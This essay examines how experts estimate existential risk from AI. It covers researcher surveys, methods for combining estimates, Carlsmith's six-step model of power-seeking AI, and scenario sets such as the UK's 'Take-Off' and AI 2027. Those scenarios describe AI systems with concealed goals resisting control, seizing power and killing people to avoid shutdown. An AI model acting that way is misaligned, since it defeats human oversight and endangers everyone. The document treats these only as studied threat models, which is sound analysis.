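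| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI authors | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI specialists in the forecasting study | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
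| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The highest median is about 66 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because the forecasting study asked only about extinction, which excludes futures where people survive without any power. Timing may also contribute, since the forecasters answered before OpenAI released GPT-4. These two differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

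The Forecasting Research Institute now also polls a standing panel repeatedly. In late spring 2026 it asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Humanity could recover from that, so the answers aren't comparable with any row of the table. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes the institute's polls as the best attempt its writers know of. Their own answer to whether AI will kill everyone is "probably not", but they still find the odds worryingly high.

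Some of the panel's questions are easy to misread because experts answer them by predicting what other experts will say. The institute first presented 23% as the chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but corrected the wording after criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, though she would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

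### Who answers, and what they take the question to mean

The 25% estimate from AI safety leaders partly reflects who chooses to work in the field. People rarely devote their careers to preventing something they consider very unlikely, so anyone who puts the risk at 0.1% has probably gone to work on something else. AI research may attract people who see less risk, since someone who expected AI to kill everyone might not want to help build it. Neither group is a neutral sample of informed people, and it isn't obvious where to find one.

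The AI Impacts surveys probably also miss many of the people who build the strongest systems because, as Portfolio explains, the leading companies publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Interviews can fill only part of that gap. Palisade Research, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, filmed 22 current and former employees of leading laboratories and has released 12 of the interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. Their reasons are worth hearing, but an average of their probability estimates would mean very little because the sample is skewed.

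Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't respond. In 2023 only 15% took part, and 58% of those who did gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Depending on what the other 85% think, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. The median for everyone invited would be below 5% if 48% of the nonrespondents would have answered 5% or more, which is not very different from the 58% among respondents. The median might then be 2% or 3%, which is still a worrying chance of extinction.

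Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the people who didn't respond are probably not very different from those who did. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid participants, so people had reasons to answer other than worry about extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about risk. Her best evidence is that participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. She is defending her own work, but this check is convincing, because somebody who has barely thought about the subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to raise the alarm.

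She also found smaller biases in different directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also took part less often, but gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

The wording of the question causes more trouble. AI Impacts used three versions and gave each to a random group.

- The first asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from any advance in AI.
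- The second asked about the same outcome if it happened because people could not control AI.
- The third asked about the first outcome within the next hundred years.

Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the outcome in the second version of the question can't be more probable than the outcome in the first. Yet the median answer was 10% for the second version and 5% for the first. The share of people who answered 10% or more was also higher for the second version, at 51% against 47%. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and some of the gap may be chance. But naming a specific cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people often judge what they can easily imagine to be more likely.

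The form of the answer also matters. All participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and they gave the worst one 9% on average. That is far below the 16.2% from the direct question, even though AI Impacts told them this time to assume that human-level AI would exist. People seem to give the worst outcome a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to four others.

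The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in earlier work, when it asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. AI Impacts replies that an AI researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought about the subject a lot give similar or somewhat higher numbers. The researchers' 5% is therefore unlikely to mean "almost never", but this doesn't show what they would have answered if they had seen the same examples first.

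News reports add a further error. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from early 2024 reporting that researchers gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment. Grace accepts that extinction may account for only a small part of the answers, since some participants wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

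A probability also doesn't measure how much people think about a risk. A researcher can, without contradiction, put 10% on catastrophe and spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

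The last thing to check before quoting a survey is the gap between the median and the mean. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, very close to the real figures for 2023. Without the person who answered 80%, the mean drops to about 9% and the median stays at 5%. Both numbers are correct, but "the average researcher gives a 16% risk" wrongly suggests that 16% is a typical answer, when most people in this example are far below it and a few are far above it.

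### Why well-informed people disagree

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement, but people also disagree when given the same definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and gave them all the same definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to matter. But people who think AGI has arrived and done no great harm are answering a very different question about its dangers from people who imagine something far beyond today's systems.

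Sharper definitions wouldn't be enough to make experts agree either. An AI system solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics, is a very clearly defined event. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered in 2025 whether this would happen by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave it a probability of 81% or more and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

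Timelines affect risk estimates most when the question has a deadline. Two researchers who agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be can still give very different estimates of the risk by 2040 if they disagree about whether anyone will have built it by then.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. If the question about outcomes has no deadline, an earlier date should raise the risk only by leaving less time to prepare, but researchers as a group didn't seem to reason that way in 2023. Perhaps a year of using ChatGPT made AI seem both nearer and less strange, though a change in who answered could also have contributed.

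Researchers also disagree about how fast progress would go once AI did most of the research. The median participant in 2023 gave roughly even odds that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, is broadly correct. But participants gave a median chance of only 10% that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories, but the interviews can't establish why. The laboratory staff may know more, because they see unreleased models and the work those models already do. They may also have joined those companies because they expected fast progress, and their shares are worth more if it comes.

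People who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about how hard alignment is. In 2023, AI Impacts described to participants Stuart Russell's worry that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 57% judged this problem harder than other problems in AI. AI Impacts also asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median participant considered less than 50% likely, though opinions varied widely. Most arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on that trait, so someone who doubts that AI will have it can expect very rapid progress and still give extinction a low probability.

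It also matters whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models suddenly getting much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Anyone who expects many of them will put less trust in practice on slightly weaker systems, which several critics of Yudkowsky and Soares rely on.

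The remaining cause is how much researchers trust the people and institutions that would have to respond. In interviews with Field and colleagues, researchers most often feared that power would become concentrated and that companies would accelerate progress in secret. They disagreed about the remedies, and some explained why a particular remedy might be worse than the problem. Researchers will lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe if they expect governments to act sensibly after a serious warning, and may raise it if they expect governments to panic or seize the technology.

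This probably helps explain why researchers who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked participants what global pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. According to Portfolio, 34% chose faster progress, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current speed. The share in favour of "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9% since 2023, but there was no majority for slowing down, even though the median risk in the same survey reached 10%.

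### Combining the estimates

The method of combining several estimates into a single figure can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose three experts put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 90%. The median is 10%, but the arithmetic mean is about 34%.

A third method uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so the three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 9. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

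(1/99 × 1/9 × 9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.216.

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.216 / 1.216, or about 18%. A report can therefore summarize the same three people's estimates as 10%, 18% or 34%.

Each method suits a different belief about the experts. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of them has the right model and nobody can tell which. The true risk then has a one-in-three chance of being 90%, which alone adds 30 percentage points to the mean. The median makes sense if a few answers may be careless or given for effect, because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are. If the third expert had said 11% instead of 90%, the median would still be 10%.

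The geometric mean of odds treats each estimate as a report of how strong the evidence is. Suppose an incident convinces all three experts to double their odds. The geometric mean then doubles too, and the combined probability rises from 18% to 30%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities has the drawback that the answer depends on whether one combines the estimates before or after the news. Doubling the odds of the old mean gives 50%, but averaging the experts' new probabilities, which are about 2%, 18% and 95%, gives 38%.

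The geometric mean has a serious weakness too, because very small estimates pull it down a long way. If the first expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the combined figure falls from 18% to about 4%, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. If she is overconfident enough to say 0%, the result is zero whatever the others say, unless one of them is equally overconfident and says 100%.

All three methods also depend on how independent the estimates are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than in people's answers. But the models' answers aren't independent, because the models probably learned the figure from similar text, including reports of the human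 surveys, and their developers trained them to answer in similar ways.

Such agreement is weak evidence because respondents tend to make the same errors. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, then n answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. AI researchers are more independent than that, but they read the same papers and follow the same arguments, so 1,321 of their answers carry far less information than 1,321 independent ones would. A larger survey gives a better picture of what researchers think, but adds much less evidence about whether they are right.

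### Carlsmith's six steps

Another way to reach a number is to divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he estimated how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform people at important tasks. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table change three of his numbers to show how much the result depends on them.

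| Step | Carlsmith | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, with very damaging effects | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
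| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All six | about 5% | about 14% | about 1% |

None of the changed numbers is extreme. For the third step, one person's estimate is slightly above one half and the other's is one in five. But three such differences, all in the same direction, make one person's final figure fourteen times the other's. Many real disagreements about P(doom) probably arise this way, and asking people for their estimate of each step is a good way to find where they differ.

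Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modestly raising the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth steps, to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.55, is enough to bring the product to just over 10%.

The steps also help a reader decide which probabilities to change after an event. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for the fourth step, because agents acted in a damaging way that nobody had authorised. But the damage was far below the scale Carlsmith had in mind, more than a trillion dollars, and the attack is little evidence either way about the fifth step. A reader who raised the fourth probability from 0.65 to 0.80 and kept the others the same would raise the total only from about 5% to 6%.

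Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying probabilities across a list of stages tends to produce numbers that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, his overall chance was about 2%, and he won. A single surprise doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but Yudkowsky's explanation is persuasive. A candidate who has survived four stages has turned out to be much stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth is now above 50%. People who fill in such a list often forget to adjust for this.

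It isn't clear which way to adjust the probability for Carlsmith's fifth step. If AI systems have already caused enormous damage by seeking power, developers have evidently failed to control them, so complete disempowerment looks more likely. But the damage would also alarm governments, which might finally act.

The estimate also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for people to lose. Nate Soares, who thinks disaster far more likely, argues that many things must go *right* for people to survive. If survival requires succeeding at six tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of survival is only 26% and the risk is 74%. This arithmetic is as valid as Carlsmith's. In both approaches, people are reluctant to write down numbers like 0.99, so almost any list of six steps makes its final outcome look unlikely.

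Carlsmith's defenders can answer that a single overall guess has its own biases. The AI Impacts survey suggests one, since people gave higher numbers to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI in general. A vivid story may sway anyone who judges it as a whole, whereas separate steps at least give critics specific claims to dispute. That seems right, but it supports the method more than the 5% estimate. One sensible use of the product of the step probabilities is to compare it with one's overall guess. If the product is 3% and the overall guess is 30%, at least one of the two estimates needs more thought.

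Even if Carlsmith's figure is accurate, it leaves out several dangers, such as a tyranny run by people who keep full control of their AI or a pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help. So by his own reckoning, the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI must be at least as high as his figure.

### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to spread slowly, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say the estimates rest on personal judgement alone, because neither past frequencies nor a well-tested theory can supply the odds, and they object to governments imposing real burdens on people because of guesses that look like measurements.

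The surveys give a good deal of support to the view that these probabilities are too unreliable to depend on. Changing the form of a question changed college graduates' answers by a factor of nearly a million, and estimates from groups with a reasonable claim to expertise differ by a factor of 66.

Some philosophers and statisticians propose a compromise called imprecise probability, in which a person holds a set of probabilities containing every value that the evidence doesn't rule out. The lowest and highest values are called the lower and upper probability. Somebody who found all three columns of the table above reasonable might say that the risk is between 1% and 14% and decline to narrow the range. This is more honest than saying 5%, because it distinguishes an estimate based on good evidence from one that isn't.

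Using a range also has drawbacks. Its ends are themselves precise, and nobody can say why the lower one should be 1% and not 0.7%. A very wide range is also hard to narrow with new evidence. If a person admits every value between 0% and 100%, evidence that doubles the odds for each value leaves the range unchanged, so she could keep reading about AI without ever narrowing it.

People who defend single numbers usually reply that decisions imply odds anyway. In Grace's words, policy decisions are "big bets on guesses about the future", whether or not anybody writes the guesses down. A government that regulates AI lightly has made a judgement about the danger, and she would rather it heard the guesses of many informed people than relied on its own unacknowledged ones. She regards the exact figures as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study.

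Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cost 10,000 units. A safety programme that costs 1 unit and halves that probability is worthwhile if p × 0.5 × 10,000 is more than 1, or p is above 0.02%. A long halt to AI development that costs 500 units and also halves the probability is worthwhile only if p is above 10%.

Someone whose range is 1% to 14% can support the programme without choosing a number, because every value in the range is high enough to justify it. The halt is justified at 14% but not at 1%, so she has to narrow the range or decide on other grounds. A government that rejects the halt is acting as though the risk were below 10%, as Grace would expect.

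But that conclusion depends on the 10,000 as much as on the probability. Another government might put the risk at 12% and still refuse, because it values the lost cures and growth at more than 500 units. We can infer an upper limit on the risk from its refusal only if we already know how it values the outcomes, and people disagree about those values too. If the loss from extinction is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion guess will seem to justify almost any measure, which is a good reason not to rely on the multiplication alone.

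Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a government shouldn't ban a technology because a survey result is 10% rather than 5%, especially as a shift of a few percent of respondents can make that difference. They are less convincing if they mean that governments should ignore the estimates. In 2023, 58% of the AI researchers who answered gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and no reasonable correction for question wording or non-response would show that the field considers the danger absurd.

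## Building scenarios without mistaking them for forecasts

A government that can't tell whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 14% still has to make decisions this year, and scenarios are one way to prepare for them. A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go. Its writer doesn't have to think it likely, and it can be useful even if nothing like it ever happens. Writing one forces people to say who does what and in what order, details that a percentage leaves out.

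Both professional forecasters and casual readers start to believe scenarios, and hopeful ones can mislead them as easily as frightening ones.

### From a decision to a set of stories

Suppose a government must decide by March 2027 whether to sign a ten-year contract for one company's AI agents to process every claim for unemployment and disability benefits. Its officials could build scenarios in six steps.

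1. Fix the decision and the date. The question here is whether to sign, and the stories have to run until 2037, when the contract would end.
2. List the uncertainties that drive the result. Officials might choose three: whether agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised, whether several companies can supply them, and whether anyone can check that they apply the rules correctly.
3. Choose combinations that differ in ways that matter. Three yes-or-no uncertainties give eight combinations, but some lead to much the same place. If agents stay unreliable, the government will keep most of its staff, so the number of suppliers hardly matters.
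4. Check each combination for consistency. If agents decide every claim and nobody can check their decisions, the story has to explain why the courts allowed it.
5. Write at least one good course of events and one bad one, in equal detail.
6. Name early signs of each.

In a good scenario, the government signs in March 2027 but keeps 400 experienced staff, who decide a random tenth of the claims by hand. In 2029 the staff find that the agents reject too many claims from people with rare illnesses. The company fixes this within a month, because a rival has offered to take over the contract. By 2032 a claim takes two days instead of six weeks, and the savings pay for home visits to people who can't use a computer.

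In a bad scenario, the government signs the contract in March 2027 and dismisses nearly all its experienced staff to save money. In 2029 a newspaper finds that the agents reject too many claims from people with rare illnesses. The company takes two years to fix this, because no rival could take over the contract. By 2032 it has doubled its price, and ministers pay because nobody in the department can process a claim any more.

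The agents make the same mistake in both stories, so it would not be an early sign of which one is unfolding. Better signs would be how many employees can still decide a claim by hand and whether a second company bids when the government offers a small part of the work.

The two courses also differ in staffing, which the government controls, and in the rival supplier, which it mostly doesn't. Officials should distinguish between the two, or they may mistake the results of their own choices for bad luck.

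### How three published sets were made

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories that departments can use to test their plans. The first edition dates from 2023, when officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes with one another and discarded the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

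For the 2026 edition, officials rewrote every scenario around six uncertainties: AI capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for nearly the same range to 2030, from a halt in progress to a sharp acceleration.

Two of the UK stories show why the speed of progress isn't enough to describe a future. AI is equally capable in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and writes nearly all computer code by 2030. Defenders generally keep up with attackers in "Slow Burn", but attackers generally outpace them in "Open Frontier", where models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best private ones. In the much more alarming "Take-Off", the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all intellectual work from 2029. They have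 concealed goals, picked up by accident in training, that lead them to resist control.

These stories all leave out UK government action so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. "Take-Off" is therefore closer to a warning about what could happen if Britain did nothing than to a forecast.

The Government Office for Science admits that its five scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. It accepts that laws, costs or habits could instead slow the spread of capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this slow spread, but a department could test a plan against all five scenarios without considering it.

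In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI*: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. They differ mainly in how fast AI automates AI research and whether one developer or many lead that research. Each scenario has two endings.

Both endings of Plateau begin with a fictional company that bets on an enormous training run in 2027. In the happier ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and society gets time to adapt to useful but limited AI. In the other, the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

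CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. It dropped factors that mainly cause or result from others, including job losses, which depend largely on how well AI systems can work alone. The British officials instead separated job losses from adoption and treated them as an uncertainty in their own right. Both choices are defensible, since an employment ministry needs to think about job losses whatever causes them.

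Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. CFG ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it excluded every scenario with an escalating arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, which alone removes 128. It reasoned that governments would not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. That is debatable, because governments have raced to build many weapons that could not improve themselves.

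CFG also considered it impossible, without a treaty, for one developer to lead all others by at least a year while the United States leads China by less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the developer is American. But a Chinese company might have the lead, and the nine questions leave no obvious place for that future. A consistency check can thus exclude a real possibility, particularly when the people doing it share an unstated assumption.

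CFG also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, although it did not think them unlikely. It wanted to keep the set small and thought that scenarios involving misuse would help policymakers more. This choice makes sense for planning, but it means that the share of scenarios involving misuse is not an estimate of how likely misuse is.

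The same caution applies to its charts of computing power and research automation, because the researchers chose growth rates to suit each scenario, from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Takeoff. The charts make the scenarios easier to compare but provide no independent evidence for them.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells one detailed story with two endings. It was produced by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and draws on trends, war games and comments from experts. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI to greatly speed up its research, but can't tell whether its newest system, Agent-4, is aligned. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and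 replaces the system with ones that people can oversee, so humanity survives, though a very small group of people ends up with enormous power.

The UK and CFG scenario sets are meant to help readers prepare for several futures without assuming that any of them will happen. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, calls *AI 2027* "a descriptive forecast", so it is fair to grade it against events, as people have done. Grading "Slow Burn" that way would miss its purpose.

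The date in *AI 2027* misled many readers. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still see a 75% chance of AGI arriving later.

| | UK Government Office for Science | CFG | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Five | Five, with two endings each | One, with two endings |
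| What varies | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, cooperation | Mainly the speed of progress and the number of leading developers | Whether the leading company slows down |
| An important omission | Very capable AI that spreads slowly | Powerful downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale | A long slowdown in AI progress |
| Probabilities | None; outside its scope | None; considered and rejected | None for the whole story; the authors made separate forecasts of dates |

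CFG left out probabilities because it wanted policymakers to consider every future and the decisions that could lead there. That is a good reason, but readers may supply their own probabilities, often without noticing. Someone who sees five UK scenarios might assume that each has a 20% chance. If the officials had split "Take-Off" into two versions, rapid acceleration would seem to have a one-in-three chance, although nothing about AI would have changed. The officials added the fairly optimistic "Augmented Growth" in 2026 partly to balance risks with opportunities, so the mix of good and bad scenarios also reflects an editorial decision.

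The five UK scenarios can also overlap, and the officials expect the real future to include something from each, so it makes little sense to ask for probabilities that add up to 100%. A forecaster would first have to define outcomes that don't overlap, such as AI progress slowing, continuing or accelerating by 2030, and say how to measure that progress.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983, and the other how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland *and* the two superpowers were to suspend relations that year.

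Every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so the two together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Tversky and Kahneman published this result in 1983 as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

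The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension of relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had happened, and that this higher figure then influences their estimate of both happening. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance, and a suspension would follow it 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%, but anyone who starts by thinking about the 30% will find it hard to adjust down to 0.3%.

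Adding a motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank, by likelihood, what the police might conclude. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee. The other group's list said that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. On average, the second group ranked its version as more likely, although the shorter version also covers killings for revenge or in self-defence. Stories about AI often include motives of this kind. "The system killed people to avoid being switched off" sounds more believable than "the system killed people", but it covers fewer possible futures.

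The forecasters in Istanbul have a partial defence, because nobody answered both questions. Only the people who read about Poland had a reminder of how relations might break down. The experiment shows that the two averages were inconsistent, but not which was further from the truth. If people who hear only the outcome forget some of the ways it could happen, scenarios might improve their estimates.

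Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of political forecasts, found that scenario exercises made experts' estimates less accurate. He had experts imagine various ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Econlib (2006) reports that their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened.

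The exercise hurt the forecasts of open-minded specialists most. Tetlock calls open-minded thinkers foxes, and they usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one big theory. Perhaps the specialists knew enough to make every story convincing. The hedgehogs did better this time because they dismissed the strange stories. If the same is true of AI, researchers who know the field well and take many outcomes seriously should be particularly careful after a scenario workshop.

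The simplest precaution is to add up the probabilities. Suppose that after a scenario workshop a participant gives broad abundance 60%, modest change 50% and catastrophe 48%. The total is 158%. Dividing each figure by 1.58 brings the total to 100% and catastrophe to about 30%, but this assumes that each story inflated the probability of its outcome by the same proportion. The most vivid story probably had the largest effect, so its outcome may need a bigger cut. It may be better to have people divide 100% among the outcomes from the start, which is how AI Impacts got its lower figure for the worst one.

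Counting cases also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second question. Among students asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake, and only 11% did if they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

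A reader can judge how likely an AI scenario is by imagining 100 futures that all begin today. For example, the reader could count the futures in which the United States and China sign a treaty by 2029, and then count those in which both still obey it in 2035. Someone who counts 20 and then 10 has given a lasting treaty a 10% chance, and will find it hard to believe that the chance is 40%.

Tetlock and other researchers later taught scenario methods to volunteers in a forecasting tournament and explicitly warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. They evidently thought people could learn to use scenarios without making these mistakes.

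### Ten likely steps and five unlikely routes

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Every step seems safe to accept, so a reader who agrees with each of them may finish the story far too confident. This is the same multiplication that Carlsmith used for his six steps.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky interrupts a story about a future arms race to ask how its teller knows the country will be China. He wants every added detail to have its own evidence, because each one can only make the story less probable. This is also good advice for readers of his own warnings. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares don't need to know how a superintelligence would win, and they would weaken their case if they relied on one method.

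But an outcome can be fairly likely even if every individual story about it is unlikely. Suppose there are five independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226,

or about 23%. Someone who examined the routes separately could dismiss each as improbable and overlook a risk of nearly one in four.

The routes to an AI disaster probably aren't independent, since most of them require somebody to build advanced AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody does, and each of the five routes then has a 10% chance of happening. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, and the chance of at least one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 20%. The total falls much further only if the routes tend to happen together, and it would be 5% if they always did.

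Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome that needs one chain of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. They gave the example of a careful plan, whose success is easy to imagine as a story even though any one of many small problems could make it fail.

Hopeful people can mistake a scenario for a forecast when they plan for safe AI. A plan that needs ten independent steps to succeed, each with an 80% chance, fails 89% of the time. Fearful people make the same mistake when they describe in detail how a misaligned system would take over, because the system's plan also has steps, and people might interrupt it at any of them. Both sides have to estimate how many other routes lead to the outcome they expect, because telling one story more carefully can't settle how likely that outcome is.

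In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. A critic who shows that this is implausible makes the exact story less likely, but its authors would agree that it was already very unlikely. Whether she also weakens the larger warning depends on the theft's role in the story. If a theft in 2028 would lead to the same ending, the warning doesn't depend on the date. But if OpenBrain would have no close rival without the theft, and so no reason to hurry, the warning depends heavily on the theft.

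The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers of a scenario can't easily tell which details are important or which are uncertain, and that an author can hardly stop the story to say that the next event has a 38% chance. It explained some of this in footnotes and supplements. A critic could look for the important details by deleting one at a time and checking whether the ending still follows.

### Testing one policy by writing what happens next

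The scenario sets from Britain and CFG describe many futures so that people can prepare for them. Kokotajlo's group also uses scenarios to test a single plan, and calls this scenario scrutiny. Someone with a plan tries to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At each point the writer asks what happens next, and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently.

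The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a system that could outperform the best human programmers. When the writers tried to describe the agreement, they realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. They also changed what they thought governments should do now.

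"Pause before it's too late" depended on a second policy that would have to start years earlier. This weakness is much easier to see in a story with dates than in the slogan.

The plan to "win the race against China" has a similar gap. The AI Futures Project quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the United States would do after reaching AGI a year before China. It might sabotage China's programme, sell China the technology or enjoy a year of fast growth, and each choice would lead to a very different year after that. Anyone who says the race is worth winning should be able to say which one they have in mind.

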